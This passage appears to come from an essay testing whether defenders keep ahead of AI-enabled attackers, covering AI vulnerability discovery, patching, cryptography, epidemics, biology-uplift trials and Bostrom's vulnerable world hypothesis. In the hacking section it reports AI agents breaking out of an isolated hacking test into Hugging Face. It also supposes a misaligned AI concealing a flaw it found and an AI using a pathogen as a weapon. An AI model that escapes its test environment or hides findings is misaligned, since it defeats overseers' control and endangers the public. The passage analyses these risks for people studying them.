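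That percentage makes the repair effort look worse than it was. Most of the 37,966 were unreviewed candidates, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The list of fixes was also incomplete, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the dispute, adds that outsiders can't see the flaws partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. But even on the more favorable November figures, about seven in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported still had no confirmed patch.

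Organisations repair flaws faster when they own the code and can pay people to fix it. Anthropic says business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and that they were this fast mostly because they were fixing their own software. It also says it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems by the end of November. The bottleneck in open-source software is largely a shortage of human attention, which more capable AI won't automatically relieve.

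Anthropic ran into the same shortage. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) acknowledged that Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by hand. Anthropic began offering free scans to projects that sign up. VulnCheck says this passes the work of checking reports to the maintainers. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the 34 reports on which the company had data, rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. Curl is unusually well checked, so the error rate may be lower elsewhere.

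Defenders can also reduce the amount of code that outsiders can reach, so that some flaws no longer matter. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic used Claude to look for ways to do this in 25 open-source projects. The security researcher Halvar Flake called this approach "the one thing that reliably works".

### Installing the fixes

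A published patch can make computers less safe until it is installed, because attackers can study it to find the flaw and write an exploit. Exploit writing is the skill in which Epoch AI found a clear jump, so AI may help attackers most after defenders have already found and fixed a flaw. Epoch AI concludes that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

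Hospitals have been slow to patch before. Britain's National Audit Office reported that the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England in May 2017. Hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw WannaCry exploited two months earlier. Some equipment in power grids and factories runs for decades and cannot accept new software.

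Phones and laptops that update themselves are much better protected than this equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are otherwise optimistic about defence, expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. They call Glasswing important but insufficient, and want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing at places that can't afford their own.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has issued similar warnings. Its *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* tells organisations to get ready for a flood of patches as AI exposes weaknesses they have put off fixing for years. In November 2026 NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that OpenAI,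 Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 others said in an open letter in August that defenders had only months to prepare. Some signatories sell security products, but the AI developers among them know best what their next models can do.

Starting in January 2027, Anthropic plans to wait 30 days before disclosing serious flaws, instead of the customary 90. The shorter deadline should push maintainers to write patches sooner, and it leaves attackers less time to find the same flaws in secret. But it doesn't speed up installation, so a hospital that needs three months to install a patch may be worse off.

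### What attackers can use

Attackers soon had access to capable models. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI took a similar approach when its Astra model reached the level of hacking ability the company classes as "critical". Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release the model widely but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

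Such controls would not stop someone who stole a copy of the model, and they don't apply to anyone running an open-weight model. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the most capable private ones. In May, Anthropic expected many other developers to match Mythos Preview soon.

Open-weight models also help defenders, including the schools and small software projects that Glasswing left out. Releasing models openly is closer to what happened with fuzzers, which everyone could use from the start. Glasswing gave a few defenders exclusive access, so its results are little evidence of whether sharing tools widely would still favour defence.

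Widespread access has not yet led to many known attacks on the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck traced 442 of them and has evidence of attacks on only two. This is mildly reassuring, but the count leaves out attacks that nobody noticed and flaws that only attackers know about.

### Weaknesses in encryption

In 2026 AI also found weaknesses in the mathematics that secure programs depend on. Encryption keeps a message private because reading it without the key requires solving a problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If someone finds a quick method, every program that relies on that problem becomes vulnerable, however carefully its makers wrote it.

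The first results did not affect any system in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better because the world was already moving to *post-quantum* encryption, designed to resist future quantum computers, and AI could test the new schemes before everyone depended on them.

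The results announced in December were more serious. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had promptly told the US government. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. The agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery "new" and "valid" but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

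The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and neither they nor the governments have named the affected algorithms. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the weaknesses slightly undermine those algorithms or break them completely. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, told people to assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common kinds of encryption. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects his remarks and other early reactions.

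Secrecy keeps the details from attackers, but it also stops most defenders from checking whether they are exposed. Defenders can still switch to the post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and don't share these weaknesses. Since these standards already exist, *r* is close to zero and almost all the delay is in *i*.

The time needed to install post-quantum encryption varies widely. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to switch and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Google's target is 2029. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Britain wants its most important systems to switch by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic,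 and that people whose devices update automatically will get the protection without doing anything. An executive at the security company Keyfactor told Otto that the change will be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff.

Even a fast switch can't protect messages that an adversary has already copied. Defenders would have needed their head start years ago to protect those. The US National Security Agency warned on 2 December that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later.

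The new standards may also need replacing. Two days before that warning, Anthropic published separate research on possible weaknesses in two of them. The method it described does not break either standard in practice, but the company said it was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. If AI keeps finding weaknesses, organisations will need systems that let them switch encryption methods quickly.

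### Did the defenders get there first?

Barak's prediction did well in 2026. As far as the public knows, trustworthy developers had both the new hacking abilities and the cryptographic discoveries before attackers did, and they warned others instead of exploiting them. But this record is biased in his favour, because companies often announce the flaws they find, whereas a spy agency or criminal gang that found one first would keep quiet. The two successful warnings therefore don't show how often attackers find flaws first.

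The lead may also be short. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in widely used cryptography within months, which suggests that a third developer with similar models could do the same. The number of Anthropic's open-source findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while the reports are pending. This does little harm if those people are defenders, but attackers can search the same code.

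Barak's argument about the time to prepare is weaker. Cloud companies, browser makers and AI developers used their head start well. But open-source maintainers received more reports than they could handle, and many hospitals and power companies can't install patches in the few months that the lead seems to last. An attacker can choose a hospital with old computers, even though defenders as a group may have far more resources. In software, the relevant comparison is therefore often between the attacker and the weakest important target, and a total that includes Google's security budget is of little use in making it.

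The prediction also depends on the people who run the strongest models learning what those models find. A misaligned AI at a careful company might discover a serious flaw first and conceal it. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, when they were supposed to be taking a hacking test in isolation. OpenAI had the stronger models, but in this case those models carried out the attack.

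## What contains epidemics, natural and engineered?

Epidemics differ from crime and hacking because a natural pathogen has no money, allies or plans, so defenders have no opponent to outspend. An epidemic ends when the pathogen runs short of people it can infect, because they have become immune or changed how they behave. Resources help only if they bring about one of those changes, and they help much less if they arrive late. Protecting a billion people also takes much longer than patching a billion devices, which a software company can do overnight.

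### Why epidemics end

Epidemiologists measure the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects. Suppose nobody is immune at the start, and a share *p* of the population later becomes immune. An infected person still meets as many people as before, but only a share 1 − *p* of them can catch the disease, so the average falls to *R*(1 − *p*). The epidemic shrinks once this average is below 1, which happens when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*R*. This threshold is about 67 per cent of the population if *R* is 3, and 90 per cent if *R* is 10.

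An imperfect vaccine has to reach more people than this. If a vaccine prevents infection in 80 per cent of recipients, a country would have to vaccinate 83 per cent of its people to contain a disease with an *R* of 3. Even vaccinating everyone would not contain a disease with an *R* of 10.

Infections continue past the threshold because people who are ill at that point go on infecting others. In the simplest model, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, an uncontrolled epidemic with an *R* of 3 eventually infects 94 per cent of the population. Real epidemics usually infect fewer, partly because people mix unevenly and partly because they become careful.

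If people halve their contacts, an *R* of 3 becomes 1.5 and the herd immunity threshold drops to 33 per cent. The effect lasts only until they go back to normal. American cities showed the value of reducing contact in the autumn of 1918. Philadelphia held a huge parade while influenza was spreading and closed its schools about two weeks after its first cases. St Louis imposed restrictions within days of its first cases. In each city's worst week, influenza and pneumonia killed about 257 people per 100,000 in Philadelphia and 31 in St Louis. The gap narrowed when St Louis relaxed its rules, but by the end of the year its total death rate was still about half of Philadelphia's.

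A pathogen that kills quickly may lose chances to spread. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99 per cent of those it infected. Within a few years somewhat milder strains had largely replaced it, because rabbits that lived longer infected more others. But those strains still killed most of their hosts, and for centuries smallpox killed about three in ten of the people it infected. The trade-off between killing quickly and spreading also barely restrains a disease that spreads before its victims become seriously ill.

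Vaccination ended smallpox. In the final campaign, health workers searched for cases and vaccinated the people around each patient, which let them stop outbreaks without immunising everybody. The last natural case occurred in 1977, 181 years after Edward Jenner's first vaccination.

### Four disasters

Historians disagree widely about the death tolls of early epidemics, and even the modern figures are estimates.

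| Disaster | Estimated deaths | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death in Europe, 1347–1351 | 25–50 million | 30–60% |
| Population collapse in the Americas, 1492–1600, all causes | About 55 million | About 90% |
| Influenza worldwide, 1918–1920 | 17–100 million, often put at 50 million | 1–6% |
| COVID-19 worldwide, 2020–2021 | About 15 million | 0.2% |

Europe's kingdoms, church and markets survived the Black Death, and labourers who lived through it could often demand higher wages. But the plague killed a third of Europe's people, and the population took well over a century to recover. If this counts as resilience, a resilient society can still suffer deaths on that scale.

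The epidemics in the Americas are much harder to reconcile with the expectation that societies adapt. The inhabitants had never been exposed to smallpox or measles, so nobody had immunity from an earlier infection. Whole communities fell ill at once, which left few people to fetch water, nurse the sick or bring in the harvest. Some of those who died would probably have survived with basic care.

Disease was one of several causes of Indigenous deaths under colonisation. On Hispaniola, the first Caribbean island that Spain colonised, forced labour, hunger and violence had sharply reduced the population before the first documented smallpox outbreak at the end of 1518. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed its ruler. A Spanish army with many Indigenous allies besieged and took the city the next year. Colonists later moved survivors off their land and into crowded settlements where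 infections spread easily. Historians can't divide the deaths neatly among these causes because each made the others worse.

Remedies also didn't always reach the people who needed them. In 1832 the US Congress paid for smallpox vaccination among Native Americans, but officials left out the Mandan, who lived far up the Missouri River. A smallpox epidemic in 1837 reduced the Mandan population from perhaps 1,600 to fewer than 150.

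Indigenous peoples survived, but most lost control of their land and government. After the Black Death, Europeans could rebuild without a conqueror exploiting their weakness. If an AI used a pathogen as part of a larger attack, its victims' position would be closer to that of the Aztecs, and Europe's recovery would be a poor guide to what would happen to them.

### COVID-19 as a test of governments

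Barak cites COVID-19 on the blog Windows on Theory to answer Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which Barak says relies on governments having little capacity for prevention.

By early April 2020, governments had told roughly half the world's population to stay at home to slow the spread of COVID-19. Vaccines were also developed in record time. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Britain began mass vaccination in December. The previous fastest vaccine, against mumps, took about four years to develop. By one estimate, COVID-19 vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

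The death toll of the COVID-19 pandemic is the main counterevidence. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died in normal years. This is nearly three times the 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths that countries had reported, because many deaths went undiagnosed and the estimate includes people who died from lack of other medical care.

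Many governments also acted late. When infections double every three days, waiting a week multiplies them by five. England locked down on 23 March 2020. In 2025, Britain's official inquiry cited modelling which suggested that locking down a week earlier would have saved about 23,000 lives in the first wave. In the United States, faulty test kits hid much of the early spread. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a vaccine dose.

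A country's resources were a poor guide to how well it handled Covid-19. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second in readiness for epidemics. Both lost far more people per head than New Zealand, which ranked much lower but closed its borders early. Being an island helped New Zealand, but Britain is also an island. American money and laboratories were essential to the vaccines, but the government still did not act in February 2020.

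Most of the restrictions also responded to a virus that was already spreading, so they provide little evidence about whether governments can prevent a release. The restrictions relied on nurses, lorry drivers and power station staff who kept going to work. COVID-19 killed fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infected. A disease that killed a third might frighten everyone else into obeying the rules, but it might also keep those workers at home.

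Preparation since then has been uneven. In 2021 the G7 group of rich democracies backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of a new threat. In May 2025 WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement but left one of its most disputed parts, on sharing pathogen samples and the vaccines made from them, for later negotiation. That August the US government cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology Moderna had used. The US left WHO the following January. Barak is right that frightened governments can do a lot within months, but many have been slow to spend once the fear passed.

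### Designed pathogens and mirror bacteria

Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and the harm they do is a by-product. A person or an AI designing a pathogen could aim at harm directly and would not be limited to the combinations of traits that evolution has produced. One branch of the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast written as a story, ends with an AI using such a pathogen as a weapon.

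Design also has limits, because the chosen traits have to work together in a living organism and most untested designs fail. A pathogen would also keep evolving after its release, perhaps towards milder forms, but the case of the Australian rabbits suggests that this could take years and still leave it very dangerous.

A *mirror bacterium*, which nobody has made, is the clearest known example of an organism that might defeat existing defences. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, but life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shapes of their molecules and break them down with enzymes that fit those shapes, so they might fail to detect or destroy a mirror bacterium.

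In December 2024 an international group of scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal Science. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that they feared the bacteria could evade immune defences and cause disease in people, animals and plants. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* adds that the bacteria would have no natural predators, so they might multiply even though the nutrients they could use are relatively scarce. According to slides on the National Academies website, the group thought countermeasures were feasible but probably could not prevent widespread harm. It would be impossible to treat every forest and field, even if doctors could treat individual patients.

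The threshold of 1 − 1/*R* would not be very reassuring here, because it depends on people becoming immune after infection or vaccination and on their catching the disease from one another. If immune systems responded poorly and the bacteria lived in soil and water, people could keep falling ill no matter how many others had already been ill.

Mirror bacteria are still a distant prospect. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* says that scientists cannot currently make mirror life, and that some think it is more than ten years away and would be very expensive. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, still called it hypothetical in July. Some of the scientists behind the warning had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and they believe that nobody is now trying to create the bacteria. They want research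 on individual mirror molecules to continue, since these could make useful medicines.

A later RAND paper, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argues that secrecy would be impossible and destabilising because the materials and skills exist around the world. It recommends that the United States work with other scientific powers, especially China, since mirror life could cause a global catastrophe no matter who created it.

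Barak expects that if aligned superintelligent AIs dominate unaligned ones, the aligned AIs will discover dangerous technologies first, which would leave time to prepare. Human scientists recognised the danger of mirror bacteria without such help, apparently years before anyone could make them. AI could shorten that time by making the research easier. Prevention here also depends on every laboratory holding back. If one released a self-replicating organism, the care taken by a thousand others would not make up for it, so the balance-of-power argument can't rely on defenders being in the majority.

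### Does AI help people misuse biology?

AI models began to outperform biologists on written tests in early 2025. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A good written answer may still do little to help someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

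*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 had only the internet. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus, using a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks.

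AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

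So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records to predict the result. On average, they expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the others to succeed. The work was much harder than the forecasters thought, with or without AI. The models have also improved considerably since 2025.

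AI helps more with tasks done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study of eight sets of such tasks in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Older trials found less benefit. An OpenAI test of GPT-4 with 100 participants found at most a mild benefit, and an exercise at the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI.

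Developers also run trials before they release models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that tested whether Beam gave novices more help than an existing model, Kimi K3, in planning to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial was too small to give a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work. Safety tests that compare a new model with existing ones can also miss danger that builds up over many releases. Each release may add only a little, so a developer could approve a long series of them without anyone approving the total increase.

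Experts may gain more from AI than novices, because they can recognise a model's mistakes. In June 2026 Anthropic published results from an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5 to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three specialist biologists and three generalists each worked with an expert in using AI. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams. The teams had 16 hours, and graders estimated that similar plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialists came out slightly ahead, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The exercises were small and tested plans only on paper. If the results are right, AI can give a capable biologist much of the knowledge of a neighbouring field.

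Attack planning went less well. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced AI user, said Mythos 5 helped them at most stages of planning a biological catastrophe. But every plan still had at least one critical gap.

As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons. It separately assesses whether a model could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. It concluded that Mythos 5 could not, though the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, citing the model's weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. The expert ratings behind such conclusions can vary widely. Two chemists compared Mythos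 5.1 to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a score of zero.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar distinction. OpenAI treats Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with known threats, but not to help experts develop highly dangerous new ones. Astra scored 56 per cent on a virology troubleshooting test on which human experts averaged 22 per cent. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols it scored 41 per cent, below OpenAI's 54 per cent threshold for strong expert performance.

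Both companies are judging their own products, but their commercial reason to play down the danger makes their warnings more credible. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning abilities that the person could not find elsewhere. Fable 5 therefore passes requests about subjects such as virology to a weaker model. This also obstructs people trying to develop medicines, so Anthropic is setting up separate access for vetted researchers. The company thinks a determined and sophisticated state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the model.

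### Materials, skill and defences

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that information is only one of the barriers to a biological attack. An attacker must also obtain materials and specialised equipment, and have the practical skill to use them. OpenAI likewise considers hands-on skill one of the main bottlenecks for novices, and Aum Shinrikyo's failures support both claims. These barriers are less effective against a trained biologist with a laboratory, who already has most of what Aum lacked.

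Defenders can also monitor the physical steps. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies that make DNA to order to screen requests more thoroughly, and governments to track access to dangerous materials. AI could help screeners judge sequences that match nothing on their lists, but it could also help attackers disguise an order. Anthropic tests its models for this ability and has found some success against individual screening criteria, though it increasingly doubts that the resulting designs would work in a living cell.

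AI is also promising for detecting epidemics. Laboratories can read the genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers, and software can look for sequences that are new or spreading unusually fast. Because an epidemic grows exponentially, finding it a week earlier can help more than a large increase in hospital beds. But early detection doesn't help if officials wait for more evidence before acting, as many did in early 2020.

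Designing vaccines faster might achieve little by itself. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in two days, and trials, manufacture and approval took up almost all of the next eleven months. In the terms used for software patches, *r* was already short for the design, and *i* included everything needed to get a tested vaccine into people's arms. AI could still save time by helping researchers design vaccines against whole families of viruses in advance, or by improving factories, but some side effects take weeks to appear, no matter how good the analysis is.

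Air filters, good masks and ultraviolet lamps don't have to be designed for a particular pathogen. A filter catches particles mainly according to their size, so it should remove a mirror bacterium from the air as effectively as an ordinary one. These measures wouldn't protect crops or wildlife, and a filter helps only if someone has installed and maintained it before the outbreak. Most of that work is ordinary building maintenance, and governments could pay for it now without knowing which pathogen will come next.

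## What does past survival show about future survival?

Crime, malware and epidemics have done enormous harm, but none of them has ended civilisation. This is stronger evidence that societies will survive advanced AI too if the record is long and the conditions that made survival possible will last.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a disaster has the same probability *p* every year, independently of other years. The chance of getting through *n* years without one is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean record would be surprising if this chance were below 5 per cent, so statisticians rule out values of *p* that high. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. After *n* clean years, they can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three.

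No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Those 81 years rule out only the highest estimates of the yearly risk, those above about 3.7 per cent (3/81). A yearly risk of 3.7 per cent would make nuclear war about 98 per cent likely over the next century. The record also fits a yearly risk of one in 10,000, which would make nuclear war about 1 per cent likely over the same period.

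The bound is the highest plausible value, not the best guess. Someone who began by treating every value of *p* as equally likely would now put the yearly risk at 1/(*n* + 2), or 1.2 per cent. Knowledge of treaties, submarines and the people in charge could raise or lower that estimate.

A longer record of survival puts a tighter limit on the yearly risk. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, which limits the risk of extinction from natural causes to about one in 100,000 a year. This is reassuring about asteroids and volcanoes, which are roughly as dangerous now as they ever were, but it has no bearing on dangers that are only decades old. The record for AI is even shorter. OpenAI released ChatGPT four years ago, and four years of survival limit the yearly risk only to about 53 per cent. (This figure comes from solving the equation exactly, because 3/*n* is too rough for so short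 a record.) Superintelligence has no record at all, so past survival puts no limit on its risk.

Records of smaller disasters can supply some of the missing evidence about large ones, as they did in Clauset and Woodard's work on terrorism, but only if the same unchanging process produces both.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that even a long record can mislead, because nobody is left to record a catastrophe that kills everyone. People who estimate the risk of asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes or exploding stars from past frequencies will therefore systematically underestimate how likely the worst ones are.

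Suppose a catastrophe has a probability *P* of happening in some period, and humanity has a probability *Q* of surviving it if it happens. The probability that it doesn't happen is 1 − *P*, and the probability that it happens and humanity survives is *PQ*. The share of survivors whose past includes the catastrophe is therefore *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*). If *P* is 50 per cent and *Q* is 10 per cent, that share is only about 9 per cent. Survivors who estimated the risk from their own history alone would usually think the catastrophe much less likely than it is.

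Later critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), deny that this spoils the inference from survival. Suppose someone thinks the risk of extinction per century is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 50 per cent. If a century passes safely, ordinary reasoning lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50 to 34 per cent, because survival was much more likely under the lower one. A believer in the anthropic shadow might object that people learn nothing from their survival, since they could not have observed anything else. But a prisoner who lives because fifty expert marksmen all miss could not have observed the other outcome either, and still has excellent reason to think that the marksmen meant to miss.

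For nuclear war, the critics have an even simpler reply. People alive in 1945 already knew that they existed, and could wonder whether civilisation would last another 81 years. Its survival gave them new evidence about the risk, and their grandchildren can use that evidence too.

The critics seem right about dangers of this kind. The shadow also barely applies to the threats that societies have actually lived with, since even the Black Death left many people alive to record it. But even if the critics are right, that only restores the 3/*n* bound, which was already weak and holds only while conditions stay the same.

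### The urn of inventions

New technology changes the conditions under which society has survived so far. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care, and it cannot un-invent a technology. He adds that the inventions that carried Europeans across the oceans could count as a black ball for the Indigenous peoples of the Americas, who did not invent them.

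Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Any capable science student could then have destroyed a city. The real bomb is hard to make because of physics, not because of anything police or armies did.

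The hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is far short of extinction, so someone could accept the hypothesis but reject the same claim about extinction.

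He distinguishes four ways a technology could make the world vulnerable. The last column of the table applies them to the balance-of-power argument.

| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's illustration | Would stronger defenders help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few people can easily cause it | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Only if they stop nearly every attempt |
| 2a | Powerful actors have a reason to cause it | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to reply | Not reliably, because the strong are the ones with the temptation |
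| 2b | Very many people each do a little harm | Global warming several times worse than the real one | No, because there is no attacker |
| 0 | It happens by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | No, and defenders might cause the accident |

Only Type 1 looks like the contest between attackers and defenders that Barak describes, and even there the possible number of attackers is a difficulty for his argument. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a Type 1 weapon whatever the punishment, or over 8,000 people worldwide.

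Persuading half of would-be attackers not to attack would reduce the risk only slightly. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause devastation with a new technology. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall in each of five tenfold ranges, from 1–10 up to 10,000–100,000. Halving the number of available attackers shifts that number by less than a third of one range on a logarithmic scale, so it cuts the risk by only about six percentage points. Bostrom suggests a reduction of 5 or 10 per cent.

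Accidents have come closer to catastrophe than the strange example in the table suggests. In 1942 Edward Teller, who was working on the atomic bomb, worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations correctly showed that it would not, but scientists were lucky not to make the kind of mistake in them that they made twelve years later. In 1954, American scientists predicted that a new type of hydrogen bomb would explode with the force of 6 megatons. It reached 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion.

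Bostrom considers four remedies. Stopping technology altogether is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours slowing dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives would help most when only a few states or laboratories have the dangerous ability. For general protection, he sees no alternative to having both strong global governance and far more effective preventive policing, which would involve intense surveillance. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that surveillance isn't the only defence, since very good vaccines might work even against a deadly engineered pandemic.

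Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it is unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Does it help to find the danger first?

Barak replies to Bostrom that aligned AIs would find such dangers first. On Windows on Theory, he cites SILEX, a technique for enriching uranium with lasers that could make nuclear weapons cheaper. Bostrom also uses laser enrichment as an example, but he concludes that scientists should not work on it. Barak sees an early discovery by the right people as a warning, but Bostrom thinks that discovery may itself make the weapon available.

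Szilard's story is a hard case for Barak because Szilard is trustworthy and makes the discovery first. In Bostrom's version, he can persuade other physicists to keep quiet only by telling them the reason, which spreads the secret. If he says nothing, someone else will make the same discovery. His lead gives him time, but there is no defence for him to prepare. Aligned AIs would have some advantages over Szilard. They could search for countermeasures much faster, and copies of one system might keep a secret better than a profession of ambitious physicists. But whether a countermeasure exists depends on the technology, however much warning they have.

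Finding a danger first works well against a software flaw, which a patch can remove, but less well against something anyone can make from household materials.

### Ten small risks

Aaron Scher raised a different problem in a reply to Barak on LessWrong. He expects superintelligent AIs to produce about a century's worth of technological progress in five years, including many very lethal technologies. These could include biological weapons, mirror bacteria and tiny self-replicating machines. Aligned AIs would have to defend against every one of them in time, because a single failure could be catastrophic.

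Suppose there are ten such technologies, each with a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, which leaves about a 40 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. To keep the total risk at 5 per cent, defenders would have to reduce each risk to about 0.5 per cent.

The figures are only illustrations, and the risks would not really be independent. If the same institutions would succeed against all ten threats or fail against all ten, the total risk would be 5 per cent, the same as for one threat. Good general defences, such as clean indoor air and quick detection of outbreaks, make such overlap more likely. But defences against germs don't stop drones, so some of the risks would still add up.

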